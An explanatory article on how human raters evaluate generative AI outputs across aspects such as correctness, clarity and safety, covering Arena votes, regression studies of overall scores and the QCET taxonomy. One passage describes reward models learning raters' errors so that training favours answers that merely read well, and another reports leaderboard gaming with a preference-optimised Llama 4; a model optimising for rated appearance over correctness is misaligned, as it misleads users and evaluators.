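# Human raters as evaluators of generative models: judging outputs on many aspects

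## From checking labels to judging open-ended outputs

In human evaluation of generative models, people judge the outputs of an AI model. An output is whatever the model produces for one prompt, such as an answer, a summary or an image. The people are called raters, or annotators in much of the research literature, and they usually judge an output on several aspects, such as factual correctness, clarity and safety. Companies and researchers use the ratings to compare models, decide whether a model is fit for release and train better ones. The practice grew out of a simpler job, in which people wrote the correct answers and a computer checked outputs against them.

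### The answer key

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts short texts into positive, neutral and negative. It is a narrow model, meaning that it does one task and each of its answers is either right or wrong. To test it, researchers collect texts and have people label them. The agreed label for each text is its gold label, which counts as the correct answer. In *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (2019), a public competition in classifying Twitter messages, five crowdworkers labelled each sentence, for three cents a task, and the majority decided its overall sentiment. Once the gold labels are set, the raters are no longer needed. If a classifier matches the gold label on 870 tweets out of 1,000, its accuracy is 87%, and researchers can use the same 1,000 labels to test other classifiers.

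Even this job involves more disagreement than the final percentage shows. The test set of a later round, *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), held 20,632 tweets. All five workers chose the same value for 2,760 tweets and a majority agreed on another 9,944, which left 7,928 with no majority. But the organisers could deal with those disagreements once, before scoring any classifier, and they then scored every classifier against the same answer key.

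When models began to produce whole texts, researchers at first still compared outputs with a reference answer but no longer required an exact match. A person writes a reference text, and a formula scores the model's output by how many words and phrases the two share. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known of these formulas. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, surveyed about twenty years of criticism of such methods. They conclude that comparison with a reference gets less reliable the more open-ended the task is, because a few references cannot cover all the good answers. They also conclude that a text can score high by sharing the reference's wording even if its meaning is different. For example, "You may keep a dog" and "You may not keep a dog" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

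### One answer about a rental contract

Suppose a tenancy agreement lets the tenant leave "by giving not less than two months' notice by letter or email, such notice to expire on the last day of a calendar month". On 10 March the tenant pastes this clause into a chatbot and asks what it means, what the earliest leaving date is and whether an email will do. The chatbot replies:

> This clause lets you end the tenancy by giving your landlord two months' warning. If you send a letter today, you can leave on 10 May and stop paying rent from then. You may want to ask your landlord to confirm the date before you sign for another flat.

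A rater who has the clause to hand, and a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), might give these four ratings. (Names and numbers of aspects vary a good deal between evaluations.)

| Aspect | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | The two months are right, but the notice must run out at the end of a month, so the earliest date is 31 May. |
| Clarity | 5 | Three short sentences, everyday words, a definite date. |
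| Safety | 4 | Acting on the wrong date could mean three weeks' rent on two flats, but the last sentence should stop the tenant in time. |
| Completeness | 3 | The tenant also asked about email and got no reply to that. |

So the answer is clear, wrong and more or less harmless. An average score of 3.5 would hide that it is wrong, which is what the tenant most needs to know.

Correctness comes closest to having a gold label. A lawyer could put "31 May" on an answer key, and a program could search each reply for it. But the program would pass a reply that gave the date without any explanation, or one that gave the right date for a wrong reason.

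The other three ratings are even harder to capture in an answer key. Clarity depends on the reader. In *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023), legal professionals judged a model's explanations of legal terms and often complained, under clarity, about badly formatted citations, which a tenant might never notice. The paper warns against extending its clarity findings to laypeople. Safety depends on what the tenant does next. A cautious lawyer might give the answer a 2 because a notice naming the wrong date may be void, and the tenant would then have to serve it again before the end of March. For completeness, a key could list the points to cover, but someone would still have to decide how much the missing email matters. A second chatbot might draw a timeline, or first ask whether the tenant has already told the landlord, and deserve a high rating even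 though its answer shares almost no words with the first.

In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar evaluation on five versions of a system that answers questions about residential tenancies in New South Wales, Australia. All five used the same language model and differed in the checks around it. Each of the 300 test questions had a reference outcome, so accuracy could still be measured by counting matches. Two legal experts also judged whether each response stated the law correctly, whether the cited material supported the claims, and whether the system should have answered at all, since sometimes it should instead ask for a missing fact or refer the person to someone else. A response counted as trustworthy only if it passed every test that applied to it and contained no serious error, such as a made-up citation or an unsupported deadline.

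Two of the versions tied on accuracy at 83.7%, or 251 questions out of 300. Experts labeled 216 responses trustworthy and 35 as serious failures for one version, compared with 234 and 24 for the other. These differences alone are not strong evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap and Liang and colleagues report significance tests only between the first version and the last. The improvement in trustworthiness between those two is hard to dispute, with the share of trustworthy responses rising from 58.7% to 82.3%. Accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, a difference that chance could explain.

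The raters' work therefore shifts from writing an answer key to reading every output. Five raters who each label 1,000 tweets make 5,000 judgements, which can be used to test any number of classifiers. Three raters who each judge a chatbot's answers to 1,000 contract questions on four aspects make 12,000 judgements, but these apply only to that chatbot and become outdated if its developer changes how it answers.

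### What a rater sees

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 chatbots. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two chatbots at once, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". Every message went to both, and the replies appeared side by side. After at least three turns, the participant could answer five questions by choosing A, B or a tie. Four covered separate aspects: how well the model did the task, its style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was for the overall winner. The median session took about 15 minutes, or £2.25 at the study's rate of £9 an hour.

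The set-up limits what such raters can judge. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing the overall winner. The chatbots may have been alike here. It may also be, as Petrova and colleagues suggest, that conversations on topics participants choose themselves seldom give either chatbot an occasion to behave badly.

With images and video, the rater more often sees one output at a time and has more to fill in. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) used 439 short clips of robots handling objects, generated by four video models from a starting picture and a text prompt. The rater watches a clip and scores how physically plausible it looks from 1 to 4. If the score is below 4, the rater must describe the fault and tick at least one of eight categories, such as gravity or friction. The rater also answers yes or no to whether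 the robot finished its task. For 119 of the clips, the prompt also stated a property that wasn't visible in the starting picture, and the rater scores from 1 to 4 whether the clip shows it.

One prompt said that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. The model Wan 2.2 generated a clip of a robot pouring the tea like water, which got the top rating for plausibility and the bottom rating for the stated property. This problem, also seen in the rental answer, was common. Of the 47 clips (out of 119) that raters found plausible, 34 ignored the stated property. This count is uncertain because a single member of the research team rated each clip and the form had no "cannot tell" option. A robot that hardly moved could therefore look plausible and still score badly on the property. One model that often produced nearly motionless robots accounts for 21 of the 34. Without that model,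 half of the plausible clips (13 of 26) still ignored the property.

### What the ratings are for

These ratings are most often used to compare models, and a model's rank can change from one aspect to another. In the chatbot study, xAI's Grok 3 ranked second on doing the task and eighth on style. A developer choosing a model for customer letters would weigh these rankings differently from one choosing a model for data analysis.

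A ranking is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between selecting the best model and finding out how good it is, and complain that most evaluation does only the former. The most heavily checked version of the tenancy system was the best of the five on every measure, but it still made a serious error in 17 of 300 responses. Whether tenants should have it depends on how much harm those errors could do and on what help tenants would otherwise get.

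Ratings can also be used to train models. A second model, called a reward model, learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. The developer then trains the generative model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings, which takes far more judgements than people could supply. The reward model also learns any consistent error the raters make. If they routinely gave the rental answer a 5 for correctness because it reads well, training would favour answers that read well. Image ratings can be used in the same way. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had three raters score each image from 1 to 5 on four aspects and tick the faulty objects and regions. They used the scores to compare 14 image models, and propose them as training data for later models.

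Finally, people's ratings serve as the standard for automatic scores, including those from LLM judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of a person and do a growing share of this work. In *AVGen-Bench*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) built automatic scores for generated video with sound and checked them against ten expert raters' judgments of the outputs for 85 tasks. The correlation between the automatic scores and the experts' ratings, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.97 for the legibility of text in the picture but only 0.55 for musical pitch. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the video models, which played the requested notes so badly that nearly all the ratings were at the bottom of the scale.

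### Agreement and validity

All four uses assume that the ratings are valid, meaning that each one measures the aspect it is named after. Validity is different from agreement, which is how often different raters give the same output the same rating. We can calculate agreement from the ratings alone, but judging validity requires outside evidence, such as the opinion of a lawyer who has read the contract.

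Suppose three raters see the tenant's question and the chatbot's reply, but not the clause. Each gives the reply a 5 for "factual correctness" because it is fluent and specific and sounds like good advice. The raters agree perfectly, but they have measured how convincing the reply sounds, and its date is still wrong.

Raters can make this mistake even when they could check the facts. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite psychological research showing that people tend to believe a statement when it is easy to read. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 used such impressionistic rating scales to assess whether a model's answers were factually correct and complete. They recommend splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one. In the rental answer, "10 May" would then be a separate claim that a rater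 would have to look up.

Raters can agree with one another without their ratings being valid. In a well-known set of 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems about the same 100 articles, three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary on the same four aspects, with the same instructions. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the two groups. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were clearly responding to something in common. But their average correlated with the experts' average at only 0.01 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article being summarised, not with the system that wrote the summary, so a ranking of the 16 systems based on them would have been meaningless.

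The cause is unknown. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because the experts also worked under different conditions, with a second round in which they could see one another's first scores. Narayanan says the comparison shows that the two groups are not interchangeable but does not prove the experts right.

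## Deciding whether one overall score is enough

An evaluator can ask raters for one overall judgement of each output, for ratings on several aspects, or for both. Suppose the form for the rental answer has a single question, "How good is this answer?" One rater gives it a 2 because the date is wrong. Another gives it a 4 because everything else is clear and careful. The raters may agree on every aspect and differ only in how much weight they give each aspect, but the evaluator can't tell that from the two overall scores.

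### The case for a single question

The best-known evaluation of this kind is Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. It started as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million users a month. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models do not count towards the ranking, which uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. The formula gives each AI model a strength, and the gap between two strengths predicts how often one model will beat the other.

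The main argument for this method is that voting resembles ordinary use, in which people react to an answer as a whole. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The same question works for a poem or a spreadsheet formula, and the votes can reflect faults that nobody thought to list. The evaluator does not have to decide how much clarity makes up for a factual error. Votes cost little to collect because visitors cast them while using the models for their own purposes. Developers clearly want the results. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) put the annualised revenue of Arena's paid evaluation service at $100 million.

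Experts can also examine work carefully and then answer only one question about it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared and ranked finished versions without being told whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour, and with nine comparisons per task, evaluating each model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. Experts spend almost all of that time reading and checking the work, so leaving out a question about accuracy saves very little time.

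The best model in that 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. We know something about why only because the experts also wrote down their reasons. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an accountant and a brochure designer might reasonably pick different models.

Win rates also count every loss the same, whether the output was slightly weaker or dangerous. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the work in which GPT-5 had lost to the human. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was usable but weaker. The experts judged it unfit for use in about 26% of the ratings and catastrophic in about 3%, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

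### Which errors an overall score reflects

Raters who give one overall score still weight the different aspects of an output, usually without knowing it, and a researcher can try to work out those weights afterwards. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models had written most of these, and the rest were reference texts written by people. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error. A separate group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

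The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far the overall score tends to drop when each type of error is present. They chose the Lasso, a version that penalises the weight given to each error type in proportion to the weight's size. An error type's weight becomes exactly zero unless including that error type improves the predictions by more than the penalty.

Six of the ten types kept a weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The other four types were the rarest.

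| Error type | Share of outputs | Drop in score needed for any weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or offensive | 0.3% | 3.6 points |
| Exceeds a chatbot's scope, e.g. offers to make a call | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| Faulty grammar or spelling | 1.1% | 0.9 |
| Contradicts itself | 1.6% | 0.7 |
| Refuses a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Ignores format or length requirements | 2.6% | 0.4 |
| Repeats itself | 2.8% | 0.4 |
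| Irrelevant material | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| Misrepresents the request | 5.7% | 0.2 |
| Factually incorrect | 6.0% | 0.2 |

The shares are averages over the five sources of text. (The paper puts the four rarest types below 1%, which is slightly too low for two of them.) The last column follows from the penalty. If an error occurs in a share *p* of outputs, independently of the other errors, and lowers the score by *d* points, its Lasso weight is

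*d* − α / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

or zero if that is negative. Here α is the size of the penalty, which Hosking and colleagues set at 0.01, and the formula assumes that they scaled it as standard statistical software does. For harmful outputs, *p* is about 0.0028, so the second term is 3.6. The largest possible drop on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points. Raters could have taken three points off every harmful output and the regression would still have returned a zero.

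Only two or three of the 900 outputs were harmful, so this method would have missed almost any reaction to them. The zeros are therefore not evidence that raters ignore harm. Hosking and colleagues expect harm and poor grammar to affect overall scores where they are more common.

The penalty cannot explain the result for factual errors. It lowers their weight by only about 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 for refusals, which still had the largest weight. The overall raters may have missed the factual errors or not minded them much. They earned £0.30 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate above £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than a minute and a half reading and scoring both, and few can have looked anything up.

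But some of the gap may come from the error markers. They got £0.60 a pair, which is pay for under three minutes' work, and had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They agreed with one another least on factual errors and most on refusals. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers checked a sample of ordinary outputs themselves and found factual errors in 20%, compared with the crowdworkers' 4%. Inaccurate marks pull a regression weight towards zero, so the true weight of factual errors may be larger than the published one. The study is therefore good evidence that quick overall scores can't replace a fact check, but weaker evidence of how much people care about facts.

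An evaluator who looks only at the overall score could miss differences between models. Falcon 40B had the highest average overall score, 3.79, just ahead of MPT 30B at 3.76. Yet raters found that 8.1% of Falcon's outputs misrepresented the request, compared with 3.1% of MPT's, and that 5.0% ignored format or length requirements, compared with 1.1%. These differences would matter to anyone using the models to fill in a fixed template.

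### Later evidence from votes and ratings

More recent work confirms that some raters penalize refusals heavily. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched several large sets of comparisons for features associated with winning or losing, after adjusting for length. In Arena's data, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, an older collection made for training chatbots, complying with a violent or illegal request, by contrast, lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. The weights hidden in an overall score thus depend on who is rating and what the prompts are. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that politer answers had almost no advantage in Arena votes, unlike in two other collections.

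In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people said they wanted with what they rewarded. They reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities were to them and then scored answers from 21 models from 1 to 100. On average, participants rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100. When they scored answers to the same prompt, length was the strongest predictor of the score. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.6 more points, while phrases expressing caution made practically no difference.

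Neither analysis retests the finding on factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues measured informativeness by counting numbers and capitalised words, which a made-up answer can contain as easily as a true one. The 2023 finding therefore rests mainly on the original 900 outputs, which came from models far weaker than today's.

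An overall score hides how much weight raters gave each aspect, which matters more once developers optimize for the score. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies also tested models privately on the site and published only selected scores. A developer could game separate aspect ratings too, but the evaluator would at least see if the overall score rose while correctness stayed flat.

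### Whether more aspects add anything

Asking about more aspects wastes money if raters give the same answer to every question. In HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers for training models, ratings of correctness and helpfulness came close to this, with a correlation of 0.94. Petrova and colleagues started from 30 separate ratings of their chatbots and used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities that could explain why many ratings rise and fall together. When they tried to fit five qualities, the estimated correlation between two of them, "task effectiveness" and "reasoning", was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, and software returns such a figure when it cannot distinguish two qualities in the data.

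In other studies, scores on different aspects overlap only partly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), overall quality correlated at 0.66 with how interesting a reply was, 0.57 with how well it kept to the context and 0.50 with how natural it sounded. Even the strongest of these accounted for less than half the variation in overall quality. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of AI-written feedback for students, 200 human reviews supported five distinct factors, though contradicting the student's input and contradicting the facts merged into one.

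In the PRISM data, models that people saw as strong on one quality tended to look strong on all seven. After Chen and colleagues removed this shared impression, people who cared more about a given quality still gave somewhat higher ratings to models that *other* participants had found strong on that quality. The link was about a third as large as before, but it was specific to each quality, since it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong one. So the seven ratings mostly measured general approval, but an overall score would lose the smaller part that was specific to individual qualities.

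Two scores can correlate very highly and still disagree on the cases an evaluator most needs to find. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are wrong. Raters like all the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and dislike the other 80. Liking and correctness then correlate at 0.88, but an evaluator who dropped the question about correctness would accept a fifth of the wrong answers as good, and these are the ones most likely to mislead a user. A high correlation also doesn't show whether good answers are good in every respect or whether raters let one impression influence all their ratings.

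### When to use which

An overall score is enough when the evaluator only needs a ranking and the raters resemble the eventual users and can see for themselves what matters. One example is choosing between two versions of a chatbot that writes birthday messages. Few people would want a separate rating for factual correctness, and most would rightly trust their overall reaction.

The rental chatbot is different, because the tenant can't see that the date is wrong. Its evaluator should ask about correctness separately and give raters the clause and time to check the answer against it. Rare but serious faults also need a separate question. If 3 answers in 1,000 are harmful and each gets a 1 where it would otherwise have got a 4, the average falls by 0.009 points, too little to notice. Raters asked separately about harm would record those three answers, but an evaluator who wants more than a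 handful of cases will also need prompts likely to provoke them.

Each extra aspect should be able to change a decision. A small trial will show whether raters ever score two aspects differently. If they do, those outputs are worth reading before the two questions are merged. If neither the reader nor the raters can explain the differences, one question is probably enough.

Asking for both kinds of judgement is often best, but the order matters. In the 2023 study, the raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these followed the listed errors more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the list. Falcon averaged 3.66 with the raters who marked errors and 3.79 with the others, while MPT averaged 3.77 and 3.76, so the two models changed places. The differences are small and could be chance, but a checklist evidently changes what raters consider when they give an overall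 score. An evaluator who wants an unprompted reaction should collect it first, or from different people. At the study's rates, a second group would raise the cost of a pair from £0.30 to £0.90.

Asking raters for written reasons, as in GDPval, costs less than hiring a second group of raters, but the reasons are harder to interpret. PRISM participants found longer answers more factual, so "more accurate" in a comment may partly mean "longer". Another way to save money is to collect overall judgements on every output and examine only some closely. GDPval's review of severity did this, but it covered only outputs that had lost, so it would have missed a dangerous mistake in a well-presented winner. The closer examination should therefore include a sample of winners.

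## Choosing and defining the aspects

An evaluator who wants separate ratings has to choose which aspects to ask about and define each one. Even familiar terms such as "fluency", "coherence" and "relevance" need definitions, because people use them in different ways. Two evaluations of "fluency" may therefore have measured different things.

### What researchers have meant by "fluency"

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single aspects, under 204 different names. The researchers grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to assess, regardless of name, and ended up with 71 distinct aspects. This took a good deal of guesswork, because 279 of the evaluations had no definition of the aspect, 311 did not report the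 question that raters answered, and 98 did not even name the aspect.

"Fluency" had the most meanings of any name. The papers that used it fell into 15 groups, each with its own meaning or mixture of meanings. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, quote three definitions from papers published in 2020:

- "judging the question fluency" (Yu and colleagues)
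- "grammatical and syntactically well-formed" (Van de Cruys)
- "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic" (Pan and colleagues)

The first definition only repeats the word. The second describes grammaticality, which is different from fluency. "The notice the tenant the landlord sued served expired" is grammatical, but few readers would call it fluent. The third adds logic. "Your notice ends on 31 May, so you can stop paying rent in March" is smooth and grammatical, but its conclusion doesn't follow, so it would score well under Van de Cruys's definition and badly under Pan's.

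The same aspect can also have different names. In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, a companion paper to the survey, Belz, Mille and Howcroft found four papers that had measured how useful a text is for completing a task, under the names "dialogue efficiency", "usefulness", "task completion" and "productivity".

The number 71 is fairly uncertain, and another team might well have reached a different one. In a test on ten papers, the five researchers who agreed best on which aspect an evaluation had measured scored only 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They attribute this partly to missing information and partly to names that covered several aspects. The confusion over names is much better established. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, looked at 105 chatbot papers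 and concluded that nearly half the evaluations of "fluency" had actually measured grammaticality or naturalness.

Some evaluations still combine several aspects in one score. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a single "fluency" score for grammaticality, coherence, readability and naturalness. The paper is about text that sounds machine-written, so a separate score for naturalness would have been especially useful. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty evaluations whose question to raters mixed at least two aspects. Such a question has the same weakness as an overall score, because each rater decides how much each aspect counts.

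### How QCET sorts aspects

QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy) is an attempt to give each aspect one name and one definition. Belz, Mille and Thomson reorganised the 71 aspects and added others from 120 papers published between 2022 and 2024, for a total of 111. (Their shorter conference version, *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (2025), gives the total as 114.) Every definition completes a sentence that begins "A better system". For spelling accuracy, a better system "produces texts with fewer spelling errors". Most entries also include a published example, and the online version suggests questions for raters.

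To find an aspect in QCET, an evaluator makes three choices. The first is the frame of reference, meaning what the rater has to compare the output with. There are four possibilities:

| Frame of reference | Example from QCET | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Clarity | Is the reply easy to follow? |
| The input | Consistency with input | Does the date fit the clause that the tenant pasted in? |
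| A target output | Similarity to target outputs | Does the reply say the same as a lawyer's model answer? |
| An outside standard | Factual truth | Is the reply right in law? |

An outside standard can be a reference book or a user's performance on a task. For example, researchers can time how long people take to book a flight with a chatbot's help.

The second choice is the type of aspect. For a correctness aspect, such as spelling, a rater can count errors, and an output with none is perfect. A goodness aspect, such as fluency, has no perfect score, because even a text without clumsy phrases might be improved. For a feature, such as length or formality, neither end of the scale is better in general. A short answer suits a tenant in a hurry, while a law student may want a long one. Raters can describe a feature without help, but they can't judge whether it suits the intended use until the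 evaluator tells them what that use requires.

The third choice is whether to judge the output's form (how something is expressed), its content (what is expressed) or both. Grammaticality concerns form, coverage of topics concerns content, and clarity concerns both, since muddled wording or muddled thinking can make a text unclear.

Belz and colleagues use QCET to classify a 2018 evaluation of "naturalness", in which raters answered the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" The raters also saw the input and another system's output, but the question mentions neither, so the frame of reference is the output alone. It is a goodness aspect because there are no errors to count and one end of the scale is clearly better. It covers both form and content, since either could reveal a non-native speaker. QCET's name for an aspect with these properties is "native speaker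 likeness". In QCET, "naturalness" refers only to what is natural in a given situation. A native speaker could easily say "Is your bank account overdrawn?", but it would be odd in the middle of a recipe. If an aspect's name, its definition and the question to raters disagree, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what the raters answered.

Some aspects don't fit neatly into one category. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) say that coherence depends on both form and content. QCET lists it under content, and the conference version describes it both ways on the same page. So an evaluator who asks raters to judge coherence has to say in the instructions whether an answer should lose points if its reasoning is sound but its sentences are badly linked.

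### Separating the aspect from its measurement

The 2020 paper also separates what an evaluation measures from how it does so. To turn an aspect into a measure, the evaluator decides whether to collect opinions or something countable, whether to show outputs one at a time or side by side, and whether to judge the output itself or its effect on something else, such as a user's success at a task. The evaluator then settles practical details, such as the number of raters, the scale and the instructions, to turn the measure into a complete method.

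Two older experiments show why this is useful. In one, eight people booked flights by talking to a computer system, which recorded how long they took. In the other, 200 people searched with two search engines, and the researchers compared the times. The experiments look very different, but in both, a better system is one that lets users finish a task faster. If two such experiments disagreed about the same pair of systems, the evaluator would know to look for the cause in the method.

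Belz and colleagues reasonably expect that well-designed evaluations of the same aspect will usually rank two systems in the same order. But a shared definition doesn't guarantee this, as the mismatch between experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the 1,600 news summaries showed.

It can also be hard to separate an aspect from its measurement. The 2020 paper mentions reading time as one way to measure readability, whereas QCET lists speed of understanding as an aspect in its own right, under clarity. It is safest to report both the definition and the exact question or measurement.

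### Turning "helpfulness" into questions

"How helpful is this answer?" is nearly as vague as a request for an overall score. For the rental answer, QCET's entries suggest narrower questions:

| Question for the rater | QCET aspect | What the rater needs | Rental answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the tenant's three questions does the reply address? | Coverage of topics | The tenant's message | The meaning and the date, but not email |
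| Does anything in the reply contradict the clause? | Consistency with input | The clause | Yes, 10 May |
| Is every statement in the reply true in law? | Factual truth | The tenancy law that applies | A lawyer would have to check |
| How clear is the reply, in wording and content? | Clarity | The reply alone | Very clear |
| Going by this reply, when would you give notice and when would you move out? | Usefulness for the task | Someone in the tenant's position | Today, and on 10 May |

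Splitting "factual correctness" this way changes who can rate it. Anyone who reads the clause carefully can find the wrong date, so a lawyer is needed only for questions the clause can't settle, such as whether local law gives the tenant a shorter notice period.

QCET also has an entry for how well an output answers a question, but its definition requires answers to be both complete and accurate. The developer could not tell from a low score whether the chatbot had ignored the question about email or got the date wrong, and these faults may need different fixes.

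The question about usefulness overlaps with the other four, because a tenant who relies on a wrong date will act wrongly. Averaging all five scores would therefore count the same error more than once. The evaluator can instead use the usefulness question to check the other four. If people act wrongly on replies that scored well on those four, the list is missing an aspect.

### Lists for general-purpose models

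A general-purpose chatbot has no single task from which to derive aspects, so developers have drawn up general lists. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a family of Google chatbot models, gives an early and well-documented one. The researchers added aspects as they found bad answers that scored well on the existing ones.

Google researchers started with sensibleness, which requires a response to make sense in context and not contradict anything said earlier. But a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness, more than some large models, so the researchers added specificity. If a user says they love Eurovision, "Me too" fails because it would fit almost any conversation, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" passes. Better models could pass both tests and still be dull, for example by explaining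 that one throws a ball by picking it up and throwing it. Thoppilan and colleagues later added interestingness to catch such replies. They also added safety, since an interesting reply may be dangerous, and groundedness, since it may be made up.

Groundedness is the share of responses with claims about the outside world whose claims a known source supports. The paper pairs it with "informativeness", which divides the same supported responses by *all* responses. Suppose 40 of 100 responses make such claims and a source supports 30 of them. Groundedness is then 75% and informativeness 30%. A timid chatbot that makes two safe claims in 100 responses would score 100% on groundedness but only 2% on informativeness, so the second figure guards against caution that only looks like accuracy. (QCET uses "informativeness" for something different, namely how much information a text conveys and whether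 that is the right amount.)

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a shorter list in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words for their simplicity and memorability, but admit that the words are ambiguous and sometimes conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something harmful. They also say that what counts as harmful depends on the culture, the user and the situation.

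"Helpful", "honest" and "harmless" work better as goals for a developer than as questions for a rater. Under "helpful", Askell and colleagues include being concise, asking for missing details and steering users away from ill-informed requests. Under "honest", they include calibration, so an assistant that says it is 80% sure should be right 80% of the time. A rater can't judge calibration from one answer. Their interface typically told users to pick the response that was more "helpful and honest", so a user choosing between a useful guess and an admission of ignorance had to decide which word mattered more.

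An evaluator can sometimes cover a new aspect by changing the prompts, without adding a question. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) listed 12 aspects, including originality, reasoning, bias and efficiency, but asked people only five questions: how well the image matches the description, whether it looks like a real photo, whether its subject is clear, how beautiful it is and how original it is. Software measured other aspects, such as toxicity and running time. For several more, Lee and colleagues reused the question about matching the description and changed the prompts. Prompts such as "a red box next to a blue box" tested reasoning, and translated prompts tested how well models handled other languages. The best model, DALL-E 2, averaged 4.4 out of 5 on matching English descriptions and about 1.8 on Hindi ones.

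One name on the list, "quality", is misleading because it means looking like a real photograph. In QCET's terms this is a feature, since a news illustrator may want it but a children's book publisher may not. Openjourney, a model trained on artistic images, beat 8% of the other models on "quality" and 84% on aesthetics, so anyone who saw only the "quality" figure would think it a poor model.

Another way to choose aspects is factor analysis, which Petrova and colleagues used. It favours aspects that raters separate in practice, but these can be broad. "Trust, Ethics & Safety", for example, covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety. A participant who found one chatbot more transparent and the other safer might reasonably have declared a tie, which may be another reason ties were so common on this aspect.

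QCET's definitions separate aspects that raters may not distinguish. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) mention correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between seemingly different aspects, such as readability and similarity of meaning, even when raters judged them separately. Careful definitions therefore don't remove the need for a small trial with raters.

### When to drop an aspect and when to add one

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. In papers on dialogue, the use of fluency and informativeness as aspects declined sharply. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because models have improved. If nearly every output gets the top rating on an aspect, which is called a ceiling effect, that aspect can no longer be used to tell the models apart.

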